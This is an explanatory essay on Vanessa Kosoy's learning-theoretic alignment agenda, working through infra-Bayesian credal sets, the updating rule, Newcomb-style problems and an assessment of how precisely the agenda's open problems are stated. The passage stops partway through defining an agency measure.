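# Infra-Bayesianism and the learning-theoretic alignment agenda: did precise problem statements attract researchers?

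## What is the learning-theoretic agenda, and why does it test the value of precise problems?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for the field, frames it as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model, probing it and trying to correct it. A smaller body of work, agent foundations, addresses the more basic questions of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, argued for starting with these questions in its *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, because designing an aligned smarter-than-human system requires theory that designing a misaligned one does not, and people can begin work on that theory early.

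The learning-theoretic agenda is a programme in agent foundations that Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018 and restated in 2023. When Daniel Filan interviewed her in 2021 for AXRP, his AI safety research podcast, she had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and about five on alignment. The agenda's best-known product is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses never fully describe the world, and people often mistake it for the whole agenda. The agenda is a useful test case for how research fields grow because Kosoy has stated many of its open problems in mathematical terms, and she holds that many people could work on them at once.

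### The aim: alignment one can prove

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy describes the goal as a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, which she compares to theory in cryptography. A cryptographer writes down a model (what the attacker can see, how much computing power the attacker has, which mathematical problem is too hard to solve) and proves that the protocol is secure within it, then has to become confident in the assumptions. Kosoy wants a similar model for AI, in which one can prove that a particular design is aligned, or at least reach a rigorous and well-supported conjecture. She acknowledges that a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, and that checking the assumptions behind an alignment proof might require physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

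She also thinks that experiments need theory, because without it, it is hard to be confident that results will carry over to new scales, architectures and algorithms. Theoretical concepts help even people who never calculate with them, much as an engine designer reasons better for knowing what heat, work and entropy are.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a fellow researcher's explanation of her views, calls the method "desiderata-first", which means stating exactly what property an algorithm should have and then proving that some algorithm has it. A programme that aims at proofs eventually has to define its terms, because nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined term. So Kosoy did not add precision to the agenda in order to recruit people.

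Newcomers often ask Kosoy what a particular subproblem has to do with alignment. She generally answers that if we don't understand some aspect of intelligent agency, a future AI will either lack it or have it without anyone knowing why or how. An AI that lacks it is probably too weak to protect humanity, and one that has it is probably unaligned, since alignment is a small target. If this argument works, it applies equally to every basic question about agency, so it gives newcomers no reason to take up one before another.

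### The basic concepts, with a coin

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment by taking actions and receiving observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has seen so far. The agent does not know which environment it faces, so it starts with a set of candidates, called its hypothesis class, and a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability. Bayesian updating revises these probabilities by multiplying each hypothesis's probability by the probability it gave the latest observation, then rescaling the results to sum to one.

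*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory post finished at CORAL, Kosoy's small research group, gives the example of an agent watching an endless series of coin flips. The agent assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases are equally likely. After *h* heads in *n* flips, Bayesian updating gives the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads, a formula that goes back to Laplace. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, this probability tends to 0.7. Learning theorists call this case realizable, because the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

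Now let the flips follow a pattern instead: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. No fixed bias describes this, so the case is nonrealizable. After 31 flips the agent has seen 21 heads and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds, just as a run of 32 tails begins. By the end of that run it leans towards tails, and 64 heads follow. The forecast never settles. (A wrong hypothesis class need not end this badly. If heads and tails simply alternate, the forecast goes to one half, which is the best approximation that a fixed bias allows.)

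Forecasting becomes a reward problem if the agent gets one point for each flip it calls correctly. Its regret over a stretch of time is how many fewer points it earns than a benchmark, which is the best strategy for someone who knows how the flips are generated. With the 70% coin, the benchmark always calls heads. The agent soon does the same, and its regret stops growing. With the doubling runs, the benchmark calls every flip correctly, while an agent that always calls the likelier outcome keeps getting about a third of them wrong, so its regret grows in proportion to time. A regret bound is a theorem that caps regret for every hypothesis in the class. If the cap grows more slowly than time, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and in that sense the agent learns.

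Such bounds are proved in learning theory, the study of which hypothesis classes an algorithm can learn and from how much data. It is a mainstream subject. The UK's AI Security Institute lists it as a research area of its Alignment Project, and the institute's *Learning Theory* page is about how training shapes the way models generalise. A reader of the agenda also needs measure theory, the mathematics of assigning sizes, including probabilities, to sets. Even with a fair coin, any one endless sequence of flips has probability zero, so probabilities have to be assigned to sets of sequences, such as all those that begin with a head.

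### AIXI and its five problems

The agenda starts from AIXI, a model of ideal agency by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses include every environment that a computer program could generate. Its prior, the Solomonoff prior, formalises Occam's razor by halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. AIXI updates on what it sees and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. No computer could run AIXI, and Kosoy calls it simplistic. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents its gaps as five key problems for a theory of agents.

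1. Computational resource constraints: real agents have limited computing power, and the priors for which anyone knows an efficient, near-optimal method are far too poor to describe the real world.
2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average across its prior, whereas a theory of learning should promise good performance in each particular environment.
3. Value ontology: AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many others suffer from malaria.
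4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI judges a hypothesis simple or complex by how it describes the agent's own inputs and outputs, while physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, which would be horribly complicated as laws about the colours on someone's retina.
5. Descriptive agent theory: a theory should help to recognise which systems are agents and what they want, although one can credit any behaviour whatever with the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

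The guarantees in the second problem face several obstacles. One is traps, which are irreversible actions. Suppose that button A leads permanently to a high reward and button B to a low one in one possible environment, and that the buttons are swapped in another. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by pressing a button, and it can't undo the press, so no useful regret bound covers both environments. Password games are an obstacle even without traps. A random password of 40 binary digits takes only 40 bits to describe, but an agent that has to guess it needs some 550 billion attempts on average. This rules out the kind of bound one would like, which grows modestly with the length of the environment's description.

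Kosoy thinks every realistic agent faces nonrealizability, meaning that the true environment is not among its hypotheses, and not just an agent predicting the coin with doubling runs. An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent and much else. On AXRP she said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". The problem is worse when the world contains other agents, because if Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, she never finishes.

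A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner can sometimes identify a process it could never simulate. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every point links to every other, or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are intractable to compute in general, but a single query can distinguish them. In a fully linked network, the largest linked group contains all the points and the largest unlinked group contains one. A commenter replied that the example is valid but mostly immaterial. Outside such constructions, the commenter argued, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate, and it is extremely implausible that anyone could specify a learnable class that includes an exact description of the universe. The agenda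 depends only on that last claim, which seems safe. Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel devised infra-Bayesianism to address this problem by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions, which can leave parts of the world undescribed.

### Do researchers stack?

Shortly before the 2023 statement, Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, argued that alignment researchers do not "stack". According to Kosoy, this means that adding more researchers to the same programme does not help much. MIRI nonetheless supported Kosoy's work, according to the introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023).

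The claim could plausibly hold for theory. If the next step requires a concept that nobody has formed yet, ten people may take as long to form it as one would. And if the founder has written down little of the programme, each newcomer takes up hours of the founder's time before saving the founder any.

Kosoy answered that for her agenda "this is not at all the case", because it has a variety of "shovel-ready" problems that people can attack in parallel. The statement supports this with 18 numbered research directions, many of them split into smaller questions. Some look separable. For example, someone could work on regret bounds for a new kind of decision process without waiting for a colleague who studies how to measure whether a system is an agent.

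Her own plan also has steps that must be done in order, though. She notes many connections between the directions, and expects that even if the unconnected ones succeed, someone will have to merge them into a unified theory. Most work on her proposed alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, is meant to wait until the foundations are much further along. It seems that more researchers could speed up the current stage, but it is less clear how much they would speed up the whole agenda.

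Kosoy gave recruitment as a reason for writing the statement, and hoped it would be useful to people competing for a prize that ALTER, an Israeli charity, had announced for work on the agenda. In a later review of her own post, she wrote that the agenda still had more shovel-ready problems than researchers, and that the number of "(competent)" researchers was still the bottleneck. By adding "competent", she conceded that a problem can be ready to work on and still be too hard for most people who might try it.

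### Two predictions

Kosoy's reply to Soares is about what would happen if more researchers came, not whether precise problems would attract them. She could be right about stacking even if the agenda had dozens of separable, well-defined problems and nobody came to work on them. But her hopes for the 2023 statement depended on people coming, and there are two plausible, opposing views of how precision affects the number who do.

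On the optimistic view, precision lets strangers contribute. Someone who has never spoken to Kosoy can read a fully defined problem, work on it alone and know when they have finished, whereas a vague problem takes long conversations to establish what would count as an answer. A small example comes from the comments under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which conjectures that under certain conditions an agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost uniquely. A reader asked whether one could slightly change the function in situations the best policy never reaches and still leave that policy optimal. Kosoy replied that this was a good catch and that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". The reader could work from the written definitions alone, though finding a hole in a conjecture is much easier than proving a theorem. The evidence for this view would be solutions by people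 with no earlier tie to Kosoy who worked from the written problems, and arrivals from neighbouring academic fields who needed little tutoring.

The pessimistic view is that the mathematics that makes the problems precise also keeps people out. Reading many of them requires measure theory, reinforcement learning theory and the agenda's own mathematical tools, and few people know all of this and also care about alignment. If this is right, we should expect few outsiders to join, and those who do to have advanced mathematical training or long personal help from Kosoy. We should also expect people who gave up to blame the mathematics, and easier introductions to attract more people.

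Both views could be partly right. Precision might make people who understand a problem more likely to solve it, while difficulty reduces the number who understand it. If few researchers joined, that would be evidence against the optimistic view but only weak evidence for the pessimistic one, because people also don't take up work that they think is irrelevant, that nobody pays them for, or that they have never heard of. Trained mathematicians are a more informative group, because difficulty would be a poor explanation if learning theorists who could follow the problems fairly easily stayed away too.

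The early testimony is mixed. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes trouble understanding parts of Kosoy's view and attributes some of this to "pedagogy". Kosoy herself wrote that the technical slant of the agenda's output left people confused about its motivation, a complaint about relevance at least as much as difficulty. A reviewer of the 2023 statement reported referring mathematician colleagues to it but didn't mention whether any of them took up a problem.

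The history of one programme is not enough to establish why researchers did or did not join it. The agenda combined hard mathematics, technical writing, a single leader and publication largely on internet forums, and it was recruiting just as large language models were drawing attention to experimental work. Other theoretical programmes offer a rough comparison, but there are few of them, and each differs from Kosoy's in more than one way.

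## How does infra-Bayesianism work?

A prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true environment any probability above zero. If an agent has such a prior and keeps to one policy, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that its predictions converge on what actually happens, though it may stay wrong about what would have happened under another policy. If the prior gives the true environment probability zero, the theorem doesn't apply, and the agent may end up like the one watching the coin with doubling runs.

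An agent that is part of its world can't have a "grain of truth", meaning the true world can't be among its hypotheses, because those hypotheses have to be simpler than the agent. There is also a paradox, because an agent that learns a prediction of its next action can do the opposite. For agents that model one another, researchers at MIRI proposed reflective oracles, idealised devices that let each agent include the others among its hypotheses. Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that this solution is "very fragile" because the agents must agree beforehand on the oracle and the prior.

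The damage also spreads to the parts of the world that the agent can model. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a simple rule and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complicated for it to model. Bayesian updating scores each hypothesis on every bit. A hypothesis with the right rule for the even bits can therefore score lower than one that has the wrong rule but happens to predict the odd bits better. The agent then fails to learn the simple rule.

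### Hypotheses that leave things out

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave the odd bits unspecified because it is a credal set. This is a nonempty set *C* of probability distributions that is closed (it contains the limits of its own sequences) and convex (if it contains two distributions, it contains every mixture of them). For a single coin flip, a credal set is an interval, such as all probabilities of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. For the stream of bits, the belief that every even bit is zero is represented by the set of all distributions that give it probability one. This set includes every possible distribution over the odd bits, including some that no computer can calculate.

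To value a payoff function *f* under a credal set, one takes its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected payoff that any member gives:

E_C[*f*] = min over μ in *C* of E_μ[*f*]

Under the maximin rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, as if an adversary would see the policy and then pick the worst distribution in the set. Appel and Kosoy call this adversary Murphy.

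An agent normally has several hypotheses and gives them ordinary prior weights. With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ on the credal sets *C*₁ and *C*₂, it maximises *w*₁E_C₁[*f*] + *w*₂E_C₂[*f*]. So Murphy chooses a distribution within each set but can't change the weights on the sets.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a second interview with her, Filan asked why the agent shouldn't simply average over the set. Kosoy replied that any average is a single distribution, which puts the agent back in the Bayesian setting. If the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin flips when only a third of them are ones, it has no guarantee. With a credal set, the agent can expect at least E_C[*f*] as long as the true distribution is in the set, because E_C[*f*] is the minimum expected value of *f* over the set's members.

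*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. Omega, an excellent predictor, has two yes-or-no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and it chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. The agent may decline to bet, but Bob, a Bayesian, accepts. He would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, Omega asks one he will get wrong, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

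Suspecting Omega doesn't help Bob. As long as he thinks his bet doesn't influence the facts, any single distribution he adopts gives yes or no a probability of at least 50%, which makes betting on that answer look profitable at these stakes. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that covers every way Omega might choose the question. Whichever answer she bets on, she loses under some distribution in the set, while declining gives zero under all of them, so she declines.

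### An urn that breaks the obvious update

So far the agent has chosen a policy once, at the start. To learn, it also needs a rule for updating its credal set after an observation. Conditioning each member separately by Bayes's rule, the obvious choice, can make the agent abandon a good plan when it learns something the plan had already allowed for. Economists know this problem from versions of Daniel Ellsberg's urn experiment.

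An urn contains red, black and yellow balls. A third are red, a fraction *p* are black and the remaining 2/3 − *p* are yellow, where *p* could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 for a correct bet.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has probability *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3 whatever *p* is. A plan to bet on red wins if the ball is red or yellow, which has probability 1/3 + (2/3 − *p*) = 1 − *p*, and this falls to 1/3 when *p* is 2/3. The agent should plan to bet on black because its worst-case probability of winning is 2/3, compared with 1/3 for red.

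Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. Conditioning divides the probabilities of red and black by 1/3 + *p*. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + *p*), which has a minimum of 1/3 at *p* = 2/3. The probability of black becomes *p*/(1/3 + *p*), which has a minimum of 0 at *p* = 0. The agent now prefers red because its minimum probability is higher.

The plan to bet on black was a hedge. If there were no black balls, the bet on black would always lose, but yellow would come up two thirds of the time and pay anyway. Conditioning on the ball not being yellow leaves out that payoff. With a single distribution, leaving it out can't change which bet is better, because the expected value is the sum of a yellow part and a non-yellow part, and the yellow part is the same for both bets. A worst case over a set of distributions doesn't split up this way, because the *p* that is worst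 once yellow is ruled out need not be the worst overall.

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, get the same kind of reversal with a much narrower range of unknown proportions, so the reversal doesn't depend on the extreme values used here. They also compare the case where yellow pays 1 with the case where it pays nothing. In this urn, the best plan when yellow pays nothing is to bet on red, which guarantees 1/3, while black guarantees 0. But once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, the remaining payoffs are the same in both cases. A rule that considers only what can still happen must therefore recommend the same bet in both, which breaks one of the two plans.

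Another established rule keeps only the distributions that made the observation most likely. Here only *p* = 2/3 remains, so the agent bets on black in both cases and departs from the plan for the case where yellow pays nothing.

### The repair: carry the yellow branch along

Appel and Kosoy fix this by recording the value of the yellow branch. They replace each member of the set with a pair (*m*, *b*), which they call an a-measure. Here *m* is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total needn't be one, and *b* is a constant. The pair assigns a payoff function *f* the value *m*(*f*) + *b*, where *m*(*f*) is the sum of the payoffs weighted by *m*.

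When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, the distribution with a given *p* becomes a measure with 1/3 on red and *p* on black, together with the constant 2/3 − *p*, which is what yellow would have contributed. A bet on black is then worth *p* + (2/3 − *p*) = 2/3 again. A bet on red is worth 1 − *p*, which is 1/3 in the worst case, so the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black.

| Bet, once the ball is known not to be yellow | Value if *p* = 0 | Value if *p* = 2/3 | Worst case |
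|---|---|---|---|
| Red, conditioning each distribution | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, conditioning each distribution | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red, keeping the constant | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black, keeping the constant | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If yellow pays nothing, all the constants are zero. Red is then worth 1/3 and black is worth *p*, which may be 0, so the agent stays with red as planned.

The general rule has two steps. Let *L* be the observed event and let *g* be the payoffs on the branches that the observation rules out. The raw update is

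(*m*, *b*) → (*m* restricted to *L*, *b* + *m*(*g* outside *L*)).

The other step is normalisation. An ordinary probability distribution values a payoff of 0 everywhere at 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere at 1, and the updated set should do the same. Write E(0) and E(1) for the lowest values that the set gives these two payoffs after the raw update. Normalisation then takes

(*m*, *b*) → (*m*, *b* − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)).

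In the urn where yellow pays 1, E(0) is 0 and E(1) is 1, so normalisation changes nothing. In the urn where yellow pays nothing, E(1) is 1/3, so normalisation triples every value. It never changes how the agent ranks its options.

The gap E(1) − E(0) plays the role of the event's probability in Bayes's rule. It is the difference between the guaranteed value if everything goes perfectly in the event and the guaranteed value if everything goes as badly as possible there, given the payoffs *g* elsewhere. An agent with several hypotheses multiplies each one's weight by its gap. This eliminates any hypothesis with a gap of zero, under which nothing that happens after the observation can affect the worst case, just as Bayes's rule eliminates a hypothesis that gave the observation probability zero. For a set with a single distribution, the constants cancel and the rule reduces to Bayes's.

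An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs that satisfies the normalisation condition and some technical requirements. One requirement is that the set contain every pair that could be added without lowering any worst-case value, so two sets that always give the same worst-case values count as the same belief. A credal set corresponds to the simplest kind of infradistribution, which Appel and Kosoy call crisp, where the measures total one and the constants are zero.

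Kosoy prefers another description, in which an infradistribution is a function that takes a payoff function and returns its value. For a probability distribution this function is linear, so the value of a half-and-half mixture of two bets is the average of their values. For an infradistribution it need only be concave, so the mixture can be worth more than that average. In the urn example before the draw, a bet on black alone or yellow alone has a lower expectation of 0, but half a stake on each is worth 1/3 whatever *p* is.

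### What consistency costs

The updated belief depends on what the agent would have done and received in situations that it now knows did not arise. Appel and Kosoy give an example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), where they set out the theory under their forum names, Diffractor and Vanessa. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, and if the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments.

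Suppose the coin lands heads. If we ignore the other branch, both answers look equally good, since each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If the agent would have said "tails" had the coin landed tails, the constants are 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second. Saying "heads" then gives totals of 1 and 0.25, while saying "tails" gives 0.5 and 0.75, so "tails" has the better worst case. If the agent would instead have said "heads" on tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25, and "heads" is better, with a worst case of 0.25 against 0 for "tails". The agent observes heads in both cases, and only its policy for the tails branch differs.

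This conflicts with the view that beliefs should depend on evidence alone, but an agent that uses maximin and wants to keep to its plans probably can't avoid it. Hanany and Klibanoff reach a similar conclusion using rules that apply Bayes's rule to some of the distributions and drop the rest, without adding a constant. They show that the distributions kept have to vary with the choice problem. They add a third option to both versions of their urn, a hedge that pays 19/36 on either of the two colours still possible. No single set of updated distributions then preserves the original plan in both versions.

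Kosoy and Appel's update rule has a precedent in economics. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) defines and axiomatises update rules for decision makers without precise probabilities, and Kosoy told Filan that the two economists had already considered an equivalent rule, described as an ordering of policies. That description makes it easy to see why the rule keeps the agent consistent. To compare two options after an event, the agent assigns both the same payoffs on the branches that didn't happen, then ranks them as it would have beforehand.

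### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

If a predictor has a full model of the agent, the agent can't have a full model of the predictor. So decision problems with predictors are another case where the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses. The best known is Newcomb's problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with small stakes. A transparent box contains $1. An opaque box contains $10 if a predictor has foreseen that the agent will take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both boxes.

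Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice can cause, recommends taking both boxes, since the predictor has already filled them. Agents who follow this advice tend to leave with $1, while those who take one box tend to leave with $10. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better whenever α is above 0.55.

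The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning can't represent the problem, because their environments respond to the agent's past actions, while the predictor responds to its policy. Appel and Kosoy represent it with a set of environments instead. If the predictor is perfect, the set contains one environment for each prediction, and the agent leaves open which one it is in. Each environment also has an odd rule by which an agent that acts contrary to the prediction enters a state of infinite reward, called Nirvana.

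| Policy | If the prediction was "one box" | If the prediction was "both" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Take both | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Murphy always picks the environment where the prediction is right, because a wrong prediction would send the agent to Nirvana. The maximin policy is therefore to take one box. The agent will never observe anything that contradicts this hypothesis, because the predictor is never wrong. The agent also doesn't need to be told the rules of the game. Kosoy said on AXRP that if an agent has a hypothesis like this in its prior and plays repeatedly, its payoff will converge to that of the policy that would be best to choose in advance.

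Kosoy said that the infinite reward began as a hack. She and Appel later found a more natural interpretation, in which an empty credal set represents an impossible event. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so the reward for falsifying a perfect predictor follows from the mathematics. An agent that chose at random would still have some chance of contradicting any prediction, so it would expect infinite reward in every environment. The original theory therefore allows only deterministic policies and treats any coin the agent might toss as part of the environment.

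The same device handles counterfactual mugging, which Kosoy regards as the perfect example of naive updating going wrong. Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. A policy of paying earns $499,950 on average and a policy of refusing earns nothing, yet an agent that has seen heads and no longer considers the tails branch will refuse. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction, formalises repeated versions of both problems.

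It also states the condition under which the method works. This condition, called pseudocausality, is that nothing may depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes violates it, because the predictor puts $10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would take that box alone. Even if the agent would do this, Murphy can pick an environment where the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes and leaves the second one empty. The agent never sees the $10, so it can't prove the prediction wrong and doesn't reach Nirvana. Its worst case is $1, the same as for an agent that would take both boxes, so maximin can't distinguish the two policies.

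The problem disappears if the box sometimes turns up full by accident, because the prediction is then tested. Kosoy suggested that an agent could produce a similar effect by occasionally acting at random, as learning algorithms often do to explore. Another fix is to assign infinitesimal probabilities to impossible situations. She called both fixes "a little hacky" and was unsure whether problems that violate pseudocausality are fair tests of an agent.

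Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the theory to agents that are part of the physical world. It addresses the problem of Cartesian privilege, which arises when an agent's hypotheses describe its own inputs. Suppose someone throws a towel over such an agent's camera. For that agent, "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is barely more complex than ordinary physics, though no physicist would consider it. Physicalist hypotheses instead describe the universe from outside, as a joint belief about its physical state and the outputs of all computer programs. The bridge transform then determines which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different if the program's output were different. The agent knows its own source code, so it can look for places where the universe runs that code, and it expects to observe the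 input the code is running on. The number of copies of an agent therefore doesn't matter, since a program with a given input is either running or not.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

An infra-Bayesian agent always plans for the worst, and Kosoy herself has called the theory "sort of pessimistic". The standard argument that this doesn't make the agent timid or paralysed is that Murphy can choose only within each hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that all even bits are zero, Murphy has no power over the even bits, and the agent can exploit them fully. A hypothesis that left Murphy free to do anything would give every policy the same worst case, so it couldn't affect which policy the agent chooses. The worst case is also a lower bound, so the agent will usually do better in a world that isn't adversarial.

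This answers the objection about paralysis, but maximin still has a drawback, which Aryal and colleagues measured with a simple program that follows the theory. Their agent chose repeatedly between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 option also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent put both worlds in one set without assigning them probabilities.

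When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that knew how rare the risky worlds were. The better option yields 0.4 more reward per choice on average, so a regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse option 99 times. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct probabilities did equally well, but one that thought only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of 609.6. Maximin protects against a badly wrong prior here, but it leads to high regret when most worlds are safe.

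The agent behaved this way because of how the researchers set up its beliefs. If they had made "safe" and "risky" two separate hypotheses with prior weights, it would have behaved like a Bayesian. The theory allows either setup or any combination of the two, and it doesn't determine which doubts should get probabilities and which should be left to Murphy.

Another of their experiments shows how much depends on this. Option 1 pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and option 2 between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes option 2, even if option 1 keeps paying more. Aryal and colleagues call this correct, since a hostile mechanism could be luring the agent to option 1. That seems right for a hostile mechanism, but if the mechanism never changed its values, the agent would be ignoring good evidence that option 1 is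 better.

Kosoy's preferred prior would ease the difficulty but not remove it. She wants a simplicity prior over a vast range of credal sets, some vague and some precise, so that nobody has to pick one by hand. Updating then tends to favour the precise sets. When *g* is zero, the update multiplies each set's weight by the lowest probability that any of its members gave the observation. A vague set nearly always has some member that predicted badly, so it loses weight relative to a precise set that keeps predicting well. An agent with this prior should become less pessimistic about the parts of the world it learns to predict and stay cautious about the rest. But no computer could run the full prior, and any agent that could be built would again depend on which sets its designers included.

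### What is new

The use of sets of probability distributions predates infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi used them to represent states of belief in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). The statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is one of the standard foundations for lower expectations, which he called lower previsions. The maximin rule for such sets comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1989 work. Kosoy said on AXRP that she had read little of this literature when she had the idea for infra-Bayesianism.

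She told Filan that the theory makes three contributions. The first is the mathematical form of the update, which can be described using pairs or, equivalently, concave functions. The second is the link to reinforcement learning, including regret bounds and decision processes whose transitions are credal sets. The third is the treatment of Newcomb's problem and similar problems.

Of these, the form of the update seems the least novel, since economics has an equivalent rule, though the pairs make it easier to use in calculations. Worst-case planning isn't new to reinforcement learning either. Researchers studying robust decision processes already optimise against the least favourable model in a set, but as Aryal and colleagues point out, they typically assume that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's policy. The link to learning theory is the most plausibly new, but it was also the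 least finished. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had regret bounds only for some toy settings, and the bounds for robust bandits came later.

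## How precisely are the agenda's open problems stated?

Kosoy has turned many gaps, including the missing regret bounds, into problems for other people to work on. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists 18 numbered directions. Nine of these are split into 29 smaller numbered items (two share the number 16.3), which gives 38 items when the nine undivided directions are included. Some are much more concrete than others.

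In the table below, an item is checkable if an outsider could tell whether a proposed solution is correct. It is open-ended if its mathematical objects are defined but Kosoy doesn't say exactly which theorem she wants, and exploratory if its central terms still need defining. We assigned these grades ourselves. We graded items that contain several questions by the most precise one, which favours the agenda.

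| Grade | Numbered items | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | 4.1, 7.2, 14, both 16.3s, 17.1, 17.2, 17.4, 17.5 | 9 |
| Open-ended | 1.1, 1.2, 3.1–3.4, 4.2, 4.3, 5.1–5.3, 6.2, 6.3, 7.1, 9–13, 15.1, 16.1, 16.2, 17.3 | 23 |
| Exploratory | 1.3, 2, 6.1, 8, 15.2, 18 | 6 |

Some of these grades are close calls. Direction 14 is a conjecture about repeated games that contains question marks, but each way of reading it gives a definite claim. For Direction 18, infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy refers readers to another article for the concrete questions, and the direction might get a higher grade if those questions counted. Another reader could easily move half a dozen items up or down a grade, but the checkable ones would probably still be a minority.

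### Problems a stranger could check

Solomonoff induction uses the Solomonoff prior to predict a sequence. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that one version of it learns to predict the bits that follow a computable rule, even if the sequence as a whole is uncomputable. Their result covers some cases like the stream whose even bits follow a simple rule while its odd bits are too complicated to model. So a Bayesian with the right simplicity prior can sometimes cope with a nonrealizable world without credal sets.

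Their theorem applies only when the rule fixes each even bit exactly. Direction 4.1 is to extend it to random patterns, such as one where each even bit is 1 with probability 0.7, whatever came before. The question in that case is whether the forecast for those bits tends to 0.7. The three had themselves listed this extension as an open problem. A specialist could check a proof or a counterexample without consulting Kosoy.

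Direction 7.2 is about planning in environments with traps, where some actions are irreversible. The agent has a prior over Markov decision processes, environments where the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state. The goal is to find the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility averaged over the prior. With traps, this is NP-hard even when the prior covers only a handful of small, deterministic environments, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

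Kosoy asks whether the planning task is also NP-easy, meaning that a fast solver for NP problems would be enough to solve it quickly. It could be harder, for instance PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. For many NP-hard problems, computer scientists have conjectures about the best approximation a fast algorithm can achieve. Kosoy thinks a similar result for planning is much less likely if planning is PSPACE-hard, so the answer would affect what to try next.

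Six of the nine checkable problems come from Directions 16 and 17, and none from Direction 3, which is infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning itself. Direction 17 concerns a measure of how far a policy behaves like an agent with a goal, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the score of a policy π is

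g(π) = sup over *U*, *M* of [ min K(π′) − K(*U*, *M*) ].

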